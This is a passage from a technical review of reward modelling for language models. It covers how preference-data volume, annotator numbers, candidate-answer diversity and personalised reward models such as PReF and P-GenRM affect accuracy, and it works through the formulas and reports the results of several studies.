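More data did make the models more accurate on unusual cases. StackExchange voters usually prefer the longer answer. The researchers split their held-out StackExchange pairs by whether voters preferred the longer or the shorter answer. Very early in training, accuracy was already 82% on pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% on the others. After that, accuracy on the first group stayed roughly stable, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling added about the same number of points.

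The loss function may explain why a model learns to favor length first and learns the exceptions later. Length is easy to detect and predicts most of the labels, so the model learns it early. The gradient from each pair has size 1 − σ(d), where d is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score. This is 0.12 for a pair the model gets right by two points and 0.88 for a pair it gets wrong by two points, about seven times as large. Once the model has fitted the typical pairs, most of the remaining gradient therefore comes from the exceptions, where the shorter answer was preferred. If something in the text explains these preferences, such as padding in the longer answer or a direct solution in the shorter one, the model can learn it and still fit the typical pairs.

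The late learning in WorldPM is encouraging for rare types of question, but it doesn't imply that minority opinions will also emerge with enough data, because the minority here is a minority of pairs, not of people. Imagine a forum where 30% of users always prefer the shorter answer and the other 70% always prefer the longer one. The longer answer wins the vote on every question, so no pair in the dataset favours the shorter answer, and late learning can't recover the preference of the 30%. Now imagine a second forum where all users agree, but the shorter answer is better for 30% of questions. Here 30% of the pairs favour the shorter answer, and late learning helps the model with them.

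If the data recorded individual votes instead of totals, it would include the votes of the 30% on the first forum. This change would still only narrow the score gap, because the text does not identify whose vote the model is predicting.

### Human preference and mathematics after fine-tuning

After a training run like WorldPM's, developers would normally fine-tune the model on a smaller, more carefully made dataset. Wang, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned both an ordinary Qwen2.5 model and WorldPM on three such datasets, with about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons. The table gives the resulting models' accuracy, with style control, on the Arena votes and on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to mathematics problems. Random guessing would get 50% on either.

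| Test | Model | HelpSteer2 (7,000) | UltraFeedback (100,000) | RLHFlow (800,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 7B | 63.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| Human votes | 72B | 64.8% | 65.1% | 68.1% |
| Human votes | 72B, from WorldPM | 66.7% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics | 7B | 71.0% | 71.8% | 79.0% |
| Mathematics | 72B | 69.9% | 72.8% | 79.4% |
| Mathematics | 72B, from WorldPM | 77.2% | 78.2% | 83.0% |

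Without WorldPM, the 72B model scores 1.4 to 2.0 points higher than the 7B model on human votes. The gain is probably real, since the test set has more than 16,000 comparisons and the sampling error is about 0.4 points, but it is small for a tenfold increase in parameters. On mathematics, the larger model gains even less, and with HelpSteer2 it loses a point.

Going from the smallest dataset to the largest raises accuracy on human votes by 2.9 points at 7B and 3.4 at 72B, and accuracy on mathematics by 7.9 and 9.4. The three columns don't isolate the effect of size, because the datasets also differ in other ways. UltraFeedback's labels, for example, come from GPT-4. It has about 14 times as many comparisons as HelpSteer2, but the 7B model does no better on human votes with it.

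The WorldPM rows allow a cleaner comparison because the fine-tuning data stay the same and only the 15 million forum pairs are added. At 72B, those pairs add 0.8 to 1.9 points on human votes and 3.7 to 7.2 on mathematics. The forum data therefore helped with human preference, even though the loss on subjective tests had stopped falling. The benefit shrinks as the fine-tuning dataset grows. It also seems to come early. The researchers fine-tuned versions of WorldPM trained on 5, 10 and 15 million pairs, and found substantial gains by 5 million. After that, the objective scores improved fairly steadily, while the subjective ones fluctuated.

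Part of the contrast with mathematics comes from the way votes are graded. A correct proof is correct every time, but voters are inconsistent. Suppose that Arena voters pick the side they lean towards with probability 0.8, the rate that fitted the small study of repeated judgements described earlier. A model that predicts a voter's leaning with accuracy q then agrees with the actual vote with probability

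0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

Assuming that each point gained in predicting leanings adds only 0.6 points to the score in the table, the 72B model's 3.4-point gain from the largest dataset represents a real improvement of between five and six points. This is still well below the 9.4 points on mathematics.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained a reward model on each of the popular open preference datasets and on all of them combined. None of these models matched the one trained on its own curated mixture, and it concludes that adding more preference pairs does not by itself make performance scale. Curation can remove errors, but it can also remove disagreement, as HelpSteer2's filters do. A dataset filtered for agreement may well train a more accurate reward model, but it contains less of the information a model needs to represent different people.

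### The square root of a logarithm

All of these results grade a reward model on fixed pairs. A developer will usually care more about how good an answer the reward model can help to find. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive and test a law for this. They argue that with M comparisons, the best achievable gain in reward grows roughly as

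√(min(log M, K)),

where K is the divergence budget, a measure of how far the policy may move from its starting point. If K is small, extra data is wasted, because the policy isn't allowed to make use of it. If K is large, the data become the limit.

The argument treats each possible response as having a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. They provide no information about the other responses, so the expected reward from any of those is only average. At best, the policy identifies the top response among the 2M. The expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution is approximately σ√(2 log n), which grows very slowly because extreme values are rare. On average, the best of 100 draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. If p is the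 share of responses that suit a given prompt, the exact bound is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The researchers also show that a policy can come close to this limit. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses and so rank them all. The maximum over √(2M) responses is lower than the maximum over 2M, but taking the square root of a number only halves its logarithm, so the gain falls short of the limit by a factor of at most about √2.

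The experiment used a 70B reward model in place of a human annotator. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena data, generated 600 responses to each with a 4B model, and had the 70B model compare them in 300 pairs per prompt. They then trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They tested these models on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. Each small reward model selected the best of N responses, the 70B model scored the selection, and the researchers recorded the highest gain across all values of N.

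For a 0.6B reward model, a straight line in √(log M) (the proposed law) explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The first two fits are not statistically distinguishable at that size, though tests at 1.7B and 4B favour √(log M). The evidence that the gain grows more slowly than any power of M is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

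Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55. For a second gain of the same size, the law would require about 1.2 billion comparisons, another 4,000 times as many. This extrapolates far beyond the tested range, but the second gain would still require a very large number of comparisons under any plausible change to the formula. The extra comparisons in the experiment came from new prompts, with 300 pairs each, so the curve describes the value of covering more prompts. It doesn't show the value of asking more people about the same prompt.

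To study label noise, Aouad and colleagues replaced each clean label with one drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry probability for the 70B model's two scores. This flipped 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The gain still followed the same kind of curve, but the share of variation explained fell from 99.2% to 95.1% for the 0.6B model and from 98.9% to 96.3% for the 1.7B model. The theory predicts that noise doesn't change the shape of the curve, but that more comparisons are needed to see it.

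A reward model can keep improving with more data even when a third of its labels are wrong. In this case, one simulated annotator produced every label, so the errors are independent mistakes around a single set of true rewards and average out. Disagreement between people can flip just as many labels, but collecting more comparisons only gives a more precise estimate of how much people disagree.

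## Who gives the judgements, and which answers they are shown

A preference dataset can contain a million comparisons and still hold very little information about disagreement. If one person made all the comparisons, the dataset contains no disagreement between people. If a million people each judged a different item (a prompt with its candidate answers), the dataset has no item on which two people could disagree. If the answers in each item were nearly alike, people with opposite values had no way to show their differences. So the amount of information about disagreement depends on the number of people, the number of judgements per item, and the variety among the answers, as well as the number of comparisons.

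Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare three open datasets, including their own, Community Alignment.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

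HH-RLHF has six times as many comparisons as PRISM, but most of its labels came from 28 people. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, fewer than 20 trained annotators supplied the human labels used to build a mixture of 16 million pairs. Some datasets collect several judgements per item. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) required three to five annotators per item, and MultiPref has four, from a pool of 227 people. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained on MultiPref but kept only one judgement per item, chosen at random, to imitate how developers usually collect preferences.

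### How many judgements one disagreement takes

Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a developer wants to estimate this share to within 10 points at 95% confidence. The number of independent judgements needed is

n = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 92.2,

which rounds up to 93. To get the same precision for a group that makes up a tenth of the annotators, the developer needs about 930 judgements on the item, because only one in ten comes from the group. At that rate, a million comparisons cover about 1,075 items.

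With ten judgements on an item, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way. If 60% of people prefer one answer, the chance that it gets at least six of the ten votes is 63%, only slightly higher than the 60% chance that a single person would choose it.

A developer needs even more judgements when annotators are inconsistent. The repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fit a model in which each person votes for the side they lean towards 80% of the time. If 60% of people lean towards A, only 56% of votes then go to A, and a 6-point error in the vote share becomes a 10-point error in the estimated share of people who lean towards A. The developer would need about 263 judgements instead of 93.

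Researchers who study human evaluation have compared spending a fixed budget on more items with spending it on more ratings per item, and their recommendations conflict. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating on each of n documents gave more stable rankings of systems than two ratings on half as many. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item could make a comparison between two AI models more reproducible. The quantity being estimated probably explains much of the difference. With N items and K ratings on each, the variance of an overall average is roughly

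(variance between items) / N + (variance between ratings of one item) / (N × K).

If N × K is fixed, only the first term can change, and it is smallest when K is 1. Setting K to 1 is therefore best for estimating average quality, but it can't be used to estimate how raters split on any single item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) recommends more responses per item and measures sensitive to the whole distribution of ratings. It also found that results look less certain once the analysis accounts for the behaviour of individual raters.

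### Borrowing judgements from similar items

A reward model does not need 93 judgements on every item if it can combine evidence from similar items. For example, 93 people could each judge a different prompt from a bereaved user, choosing between a religious and a secular reply. Their votes would estimate the share of people who prefer the religious reply as precisely as 93 votes on one prompt, if that share is the same for every prompt. If the share is 90% on half of the prompts and 30% on the other half, a model that treats them all alike will estimate 60%, which is wrong for every prompt.

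*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) assumes, more generally, that each annotator's reward function is Lipschitz continuous, so replacing an answer with another at distance d changes the reward by at most Kd, for some constant K. Replacing both answers in a pair this way changes the gap between their rewards by at most 2Kd. The sigmoid that converts this gap into a choice probability has a slope of at most 1/4, so the probability changes by at most Kd/2. The same limit holds for the average over any group of annotators. If Kd is 0.1, votes on one pair can therefore be used to estimate votes on a neighbouring pair with an error of at most 5 percentage points, plus sampling error.

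It is hard to measure how similar two answers are. Two messages of condolence that differ by one line of scripture are close in wording, but some readers will find them very different. A larger model may well learn a better measure of similarity, which is one way more parameters could make up for missing judgements. I would not count on this for values that rarely appear in the comparisons.

### More people, or more from each person

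A model also has to generalise from the people in its training data to everyone else. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derive a bound for this. With m raters who each judge n comparisons, the gap between a predictor's loss on the training data and its loss on the whole population is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

[g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))] / (3m), where g = ln(2/δ).

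W is how much the loss varies, on average, across comparisons by the same rater, and B is how much the average loss varies between raters. More comparisons per rater reduce W/n but do not change B.

Suppose W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, with a loss that runs from 0 to 1. If 100 raters judge 100 comparisons each, the bound is 0.043. Unlimited comparisons from the same 100 raters would only reduce it to 0.042. If 10,000 raters judge one comparison each, the bound is 0.006, with the same total number of comparisons as in the first case.

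For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is always lowest with one comparison per rater. But a developer who wants to model disagreement needs more than one from each person to learn which preferences go together. The bound limits how misleading the training loss can be, and a predictor's training loss could be accurate even if the predictor captures nothing about individuals. It therefore seems sensible for developers to recruit many people and collect at least a few comparisons from each.

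No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have isolated the effect of the number of annotators by varying it while holding the number of comparisons fixed. Barreto and colleagues report that the advantage of their personalised reward model over one that ignores the user grows with the number of raters and with how much the raters' preferences differ. This does not show how to divide a budget between recruiting more annotators and collecting more comparisons from each. In *ResponseRank*, smaller training sets contain fewer annotators as well as fewer comparisons, because the sampling procedure adds each annotator's comparisons as a block.

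There is better evidence on which people a model predicts badly. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) trained 15 algorithms on 46 datasets in which annotators rated texts for qualities such as politeness or hate speech. The algorithms made larger errors on annotators whose ratings differed more often from other people's ratings of the same text. They did not do significantly worse on annotators who had rated a smaller share of the texts.

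The study is correlational, and its annotators rated short texts rather than comparing chatbot answers. Some of the annotators who disagreed most may also have been careless, in which case no algorithm could have predicted their ratings. But the pattern makes sense, because methods that fill in one person's ratings from those of others work best for people who resemble the rest. A preference dataset can become much larger without adding many people who resemble the outliers.

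### When every candidate answer leans the same way

Even the right group of people can reveal their different preferences only if they are shown answers they would disagree about. In Zhang and colleagues' example of the bereaved user, some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, people's choices don't reveal which kind of reply they would want.

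The formula for the score gap makes this exact. Suppose a person's reward for an answer is w × f + u, where f is how religious the answer is, w is how much this person values that, and u covers everything else. The gap between A and B is

w(f_A − f_B) + (u_A − u_B).

If f_A equals f_B, every value of w predicts the same choices, so extra comparisons, annotators or parameters cannot recover w.

To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 each from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for writing help or travel tips, and picked one of four answers. One was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers chose two others that took opposite sides on a dimension of values, and a third that was balanced. Most sets of answers used one of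 two dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

A participant's score on each dimension is the average of their choices, where a traditional or survival answer counts as 0, a balanced one as 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression one as 1. Scores varied widely within every country, but their distributions were similar across countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the countries were similar because the prompts were not political. This suggests that nationality is a poor substitute for individual preferences, at least for everyday requests.

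The spread within countries probably overstates how much people differ. The scores leave out every choice of the default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%. A typical American's score on one dimension is therefore based on about three choices. Even people who picked at random among the other three answers would get scores with a standard deviation of about 0.25. The popularity of the default answer also suggests that many people were happy with what the model would have written anyway.

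Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, and used GPT-4o to classify the replies. In English, almost all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of the participants scored within the range the models covered. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

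When a model generated four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival answer. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, did not reliably make the values in the answers more varied. If only 15% of sets contain a traditional answer, collecting the 930 useful judgements from the earlier calculation takes about 6,200 comparisons, even if the model can pool all similar items.

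As a remedy, the researchers propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this with a simple prompt asking one model for "four responses that represent diverse values". Coverage rose to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival answers, which would cut the 6,200 comparisons to about 1,550.

They also measured the effect on training. They took about 5,500 prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate answers to each: independent samples from one model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from one model. GPT-4o chose the answer in each set that best fitted a given value, and the researchers trained Llama models of two sizes on these choices. The table shows how often the answers of models trained with Direct Preference Optimization beat those of their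 untrained versions on the target value. A rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Target value | Model size | One model | 21 models | Negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 8B | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Traditional | 70B | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Survival | 8B | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Survival | 70B | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Secular-rational | 8B | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
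| Secular-rational | 70B | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Self-expression | 8B | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Self-expression | 70B | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

Replacing the 21 models' answers with negatively correlated ones raised results by 12 to 33 points. Increasing model size from 8B to 70B changed results by at most 9 points and lowered eight of the twelve. Each model was compared with its own starting point, so these results show how much training changed each size, not which size is better. Across the four training methods tested, negatively correlated answers gave the best result in 31 of 32 cases.

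In this experiment GPT-4o both made the choices and graded the outcome, applying one value at a time. The results therefore show that suitable answers let a model learn a preference that is not apparent from ordinary candidates, but not that a model trained on a mixed population would represent several groups at once. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested the benefit only on these two dimensions.

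Community Alignment applies the method to real annotators, who chose among three negatively correlated answers and a default one on the first turn of each conversation. The dataset includes subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity for all five countries, but every annotator had to know some English, and the sample is more educated than the researchers had intended. Even among the 2,582 prompts with ten or more annotators, most have too few to measure a 60/40 split, so models still have to pool data from similar prompts.

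If a developer fits a single reward score to judgements of deliberately varied answers, adding more traditional answers can change which answer wins the Borda count.

### More prompts or more answers per prompt

Researchers studied how many answers to collect for each prompt before they studied the values in those answers. In *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) fixed the total number of answers and varied how many each prompt received. With 48,000 answers, they could rank two for each of 24,000 prompts, three for each of 16,000, or four for each of 12,000. As the number of answers per prompt increased, LLaMA 7B's average reward score rose from 55.2 to 55.9 to 57.5, and the smaller OPT-1.3B's rose from 53.8 to 54.7 to 55.3. Song and colleagues concluded that adding answers per prompt helps more than adding prompts.

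The comparison favours longer rankings. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, so 12,000 prompts yield 72,000 comparisons, against 24,000 when each prompt has two answers. The additional answers also came from two other models, which adds variety. A reward model, not a person, ranked the answers for this experiment, and another reward model graded the results.

By contrast, the later paper *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that varying the prompts improved a reward model more than varying the answers did, as measured by how well it picked the best of several answers. The difference may be because 60% of the training data were mathematics and code, where a new prompt is a new problem to solve. In policy training, most of the gain from sampling more answers per prompt came from increasing the number from one to four. With 16 answers, performance dropped markedly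 on AlignBench, the paper's test of general preferences.

More prompts don't always help the policy either. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found no improvement from adding new prompts to the reinforcement-learning stage. The reward model already rated the policy's answers above the reference answers on about 90% of the new prompts, so there was little left to learn. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares methods for choosing which two answers to each prompt to label, with a language model as the judge. All four studies measure success against a single standard of quality, so their advice on spending a labelling budget may not suit a developer who wants to learn where people disagree.

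## Telling the model whose preference it is

A reward model can score the same answer differently for different people only if its input includes something about the person. A personalised reward model receives that information, which may be a user's identifier, a written profile or some of the user's earlier choices. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, except that the reward r now depends on the user u as well as on the prompt x and the answer:

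P(u prefers A to B) = σ(r(u, x, A) − r(u, x, B)).

In the earlier 60/40 example, such a model can rank A higher for the people who prefer it and B higher for everyone else, so the only remaining limit is how consistently each person chooses.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such information can help. It uses 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user of a question-and-answer site. Every question comes with a list of about five points that the user wanted the answer to cover. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covers these points and one that avoids them, and a reward model has to pick the one that covers them. Without any information about the user, Gemini 3 Flash itself picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject, compared with 98% to 99% when it was given the list.

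The model was the same in both conditions, so the gain came from the information. This gain is probably close to the largest possible, because the list almost gives the model the answer, whereas a deployed system would have to infer the user's wishes. Accuracy without the list was well above 50% partly because most people would want many of the listed points. Human raters also found the rejected answers slightly less helpful in general.

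Ma and colleagues found that adding a user's past questions to the input of ordinary reward models lowered their accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the models never having seen such input in training. When a separate model first turned the past questions into a list of the user's likely wishes, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level.

### Shared base functions and personal weights

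The most direct approach is to train a separate reward model for each user, but this takes more than 500 comparisons per person, according to Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Their method, PReF, assumes that people care about the same few qualities and differ in how much weight they give to each. User i's reward is

r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 φ_1(x, y) + λ_i2 φ_2(x, y) + … + λ_iJ φ_J(x, y).

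The base functions φ are the J outputs of one neural network that all users share. The weights λ belong to the user.

Suppose φ_1 measures detail and φ_2 measures warmth. Answer A scores 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, and answer B scores 0 and 1. A user with weights of 1 and 0.5 gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 0.5, so the chance of choosing A is σ(1.5), or 82%. A user with weights of −0.5 and 1 gives A a reward of −1 and B a reward of 1, and chooses A 12% of the time. In PReF, nobody names the qualities in advance, so training has to find both the base functions and the weights.

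The training data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. An entry is 1 if the user prefers the first answer and 0 if not, and most entries are missing. These entries depend on a second table, which contains every user's score gap on every pair. If the assumption holds, each gap is a sum of J terms, and each term is a user's weight multiplied by a difference in base scores. The experiment on PRISM, the dataset of value-laden conversations, had 1,500 users and 2,262 pairs, and therefore about 3.4 million gaps. With six base functions, about 22,600 numbers determine all the gaps, six for each user and six for each pair, so a preference table that is 97% empty can be enough to estimate them.

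PReF first applies a singular value decomposition to the observed choices, a standard way to approximate a large table by a product of two thin ones. This gives rough initial values for the weights and base scores. PReF then adjusts the weights and the network together to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The initial values matter because the weights and base functions multiply each other, and training from random values often ends in a poor solution. The solution is also not unique, since doubling every base score and halving every weight leaves all the predictions unchanged. A penalty on large weights controls the scale.

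For a new user, PReF keeps the base functions fixed and estimates only the J weights by ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution. After each answer, PReF selects the pair of responses whose predicted score gap is most uncertain given the answers so far. If earlier questions mostly contrasted formal with informal responses, for example, the next one might contrast long with short. Shenfeld and colleagues estimate the weights from 10 to 20 questions, and 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random. The estimates are necessarily coarse because 15 choices between two options carry at most 15 bits, or 2.5 bits for each of six weights, which is enough to distinguish five or six levels of each.

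The researchers also tried PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. PReF learned each volunteer's weights from 15 comparisons, and the volunteer then made 15 more between a default GPT-4o answer and a personalised revision of it. Volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Some preferred it almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the base functions covered too few qualities for the indifferent group. The functions came from simulated users who varied in seven traits, such as length, formality and humour. PReF cannot represent a preference that its base functions don't cover, even if the user answers more questions.

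### What size and data add

In PReF, model size and the amount of training data determine how good the base functions are, and the user's answers determine the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues varied both size and data on PRISM. They couldn't use the original judgements because no two participants had judged the same pair, so they had GPT-4o judge each pair in the role of 50 of the participants, based on their survey profiles. This produced about 110,000 judgements.

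Predictions improved with more data and generally with larger networks, but the gap between network sizes narrowed as the training set grew. Larger networks may start with more useful features from pre-training, which smaller ones can learn from enough judgements. It is also possible that all the sizes were approaching the same ceiling, because GPT-4o following a written profile is probably more regular than a real person, and a small network may be able to learn its preferences fully. PReF's default network has only 0.5B parameters.

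With 40 answers per user, adding base functions helped up to about six and made little difference after that. More base functions can express more tastes, but each one adds a weight that the model must estimate from the same 40 answers.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) test larger models on real judgements in *P-GenRM*. P-GenRM reads three of a user's earlier choices, writes a description of what the user seems to want in the current situation, turns that description into weighted criteria, and scores the candidate answers by them. The test sets contain votes from 131 Chatbot Arena users and 720 PRISM participants, filtered to keep prompts where personal taste is likely to matter. All the models in the table come from Llama 3.1.

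| Reward model | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score for all users | 67.2% | 71.1% | 63.3% | 63.4% |
| Score that also uses a written persona | 69.8% | 72.1% | 62.8% | 63.7% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% | 66.2% |

On PRISM, going from 8B to 70B adds almost nothing to the single score, and the 8B P-GenRM scores nearly two points higher than the 70B single score. On Arena, the larger size raises the single score by about four points and P-GenRM by less than one. Standard errors are about 0.7 points for PRISM and 2 for Arena. The size comparison is imperfect because the researchers trained the 70B models with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters.

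P-GenRM's advantage comes from both the user's choices and its written reasoning, which it learned from examples by a stronger model, OpenAI's o3. Using Llama models as judges without further training better isolates the effect of the choices. On PRISM, the 8B judge scored 52.0% with no information about the user, 53.0% with demographic details, and 56.2% with earlier choices. The 70B judge scored 54.0% with no information. Adding a handful of the user's earlier choices therefore raised the score more than increasing the parameters about ninefold, but both judges still scored far below the trained models.

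Ma and colleagues compared more sizes on their benchmark. The table gives simple averages over the three subjects for models that received no information about the user. The sampling error is about ±1.7 points.

| Model family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 | 54.4% (1.8B) | 70.9% (7B) | 65.9% (20B) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 66.9% (1B) | 66.8% (3B) | 68.5% (8B) |
| R3 | 65.9% (4B) | 68.1% (8B) | 69.6% (14B) |
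| mR3 | 65.7% (4B) | 66.0% (8B) | 63.8% (14B) |

Accuracy rises steadily with size in only one model family, R3. In InternLM2, the 20B model is five points less accurate than the 7B model. These results fit the argument about missing information, because extra parameters can't reveal what an unknown user wanted. They don't test whether a larger model uses a profile better.

A second experiment, by Ma and colleagues, comes closer to that question. They trained five kinds of reward model on Arena data, starting from Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested each with and without a profile. They conclude that parameter count does not strictly determine performance. Without a profile, the plain Bradley–Terry model scored 69% to 71% at 3B and 58% to 61% at 8B. With two of the other methods, the 3B model also scored higher on all three subjects. With a fourth method, Variational Preference Learning,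 the 8B model scored 4 to 13 points higher. Adding the profile raised the 8B models' accuracy in 12 of 15 cases, by 0.1 to 7.4 points, and had mixed effects at 3B.

The larger Bradley–Terry model's deficit of ten points or more is more likely to reflect how well each model generalised from Arena votes to a different kind of question than how well it can represent individuals, since the training and test data come from different sources. The experiment shows that size alone doesn't predict which model will do better, but it is weak evidence that small models are better at personalisation.

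### How many judgements from each person

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of earlier choices that P-GenRM uses. On the Arena test, the 8B model's accuracy was 59.8% with one pair of answers per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. They settled on three, arguing that this is the fewest choices that can show a consistent pattern.

The flat step from three choices to four doesn't show that three are enough. Suppose a model only has to learn whether a user prefers long or short answers, and goes by the majority of the user's choices. If each choice reflects the user's real preference with probability 0.8, the model identifies that preference 80% of the time from one choice and 90% from three. A fourth choice adds nothing, because it can only confirm the majority or create a tie. A fifth raises the figure to 94%. P-GenRM does something more complicated than counting,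 but the experiment stopped at four choices, where even this simple model would show no gain over three.

PReF did keep improving as users made more choices. With simulated users, its answers beat the default ones 77% of the time after five choices, 83% after ten and 85% after 20. Variational Preference Learning, which compresses a user's choices into a single vector and feeds it to the reward model, scored 78%, 80% and 80% on the same test. The number of useful judgements therefore seems to depend on the method as well as the user.

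When a user has made few choices, a model can also use the choices of people with similar tastes. P-GenRM sorts users into 50 clusters according to its descriptions of their preferences. To judge an answer, it generates several scores based on the user's own choices and several based on the choices of the most similar users in the cluster. It then averages each set of scores and adds the two averages to get the final score.

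| Scores from own choices | Scores from similar users | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 | 0 | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 | 0 | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 | 8 | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 0 | 8 | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Adding scores from eight similar users to 16 from the user's own choices raises accuracy by 2.0 points on Arena and 1.4 on PRISM. But 32 scores from the user's own choices do almost as well, and the difference is well within the standard errors. The main benefit of adding similar users may therefore be less computation, since it requires 24 scores instead of 32.

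Going from eight to 16 similar users removes the whole gain. The formula averages the borrowed scores before adding them, so 16 users carry no more total weight than eight, and the extra eight are less like the user. With similar users alone, accuracy on PRISM is 57.7%, lower than the single score for everyone in the earlier table, so similar users' choices are a poor replacement for the person's own.

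P-GenRM did not do noticeably worse for people with unusual tastes. Its accuracy on PRISM was 65.2% averaged over clusters and 65.3% averaged over judgements, even though the clusters range from 18 to 930 judgements. But the clusters come from the model's own descriptions, so a minority whose preferences it described wrongly might not appear as a separate cluster.

### What each new user costs

A provider with a million users can't store a million large reward models. If each had 0.5B parameters, as PReF's network does, the total would be 500 trillion parameters. Storing two weights per user would require only two million numbers.

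*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how the number of trainable parameters grows with the number of users. It stays constant for methods that put the user's information in the input, such as Variational Preference Learning, and grows in proportion to the number of users for methods that store separate parameters for each one. The paper's own method, Meta Reward Modeling, also stores parameters for each user, but only the weights on two base functions. It had the fewest parameters at every number of users examined, because its shared part is small too. This count excludes the frozen 8B reward model that supplies its inputs.

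Input-based methods keep the parameter count constant, but the provider still has to store each user's history, and the model has to process it. P-GenRM took 14 minutes on eight GPUs to score the Arena test set with one score per answer, and 23 minutes with 16 of the user's own scores and eight borrowed ones.

Meta Reward Modeling differs from PReF mainly in where a new user's weights begin. It learns shared starting weights w_0, and moves them for each user by a step of gradient descent on that user's choices:

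w_u = w_0 − α × (gradient of user u's loss at w_0),

where α sets the size of the step. During training, the method takes this step using a tenth of a user's data and checks the resulting weights on the rest. It then adjusts w_0 and the base functions so that the next such step will work better. The technique is a form of meta-learning, in which training aims for a model that adapts well.

The starting point matters most for new users. Before a user has answered any questions, Meta Reward Modeling scores responses by the shared weights, much as an ordinary reward model would. PReF's penalty instead pulls a new user's weights towards zero, where every response gets the same score, so PReF can't rank responses until the user has answered some questions.

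### When there is too little data

On real judgements, personalisation has often improved accuracy little, if at all. Cai and colleagues tested it on 1,287 PRISM participants with about six conversations each, half for learning and half for testing. A model that scored responses the same way for everyone reached 64.4% accuracy. None of the five existing personalised methods beat it, with scores between 61.5% and 64.4%. Meta Reward Modeling reached 65.3% with a newer underlying frozen model, and 64.9% with the older one that most of the other methods used.

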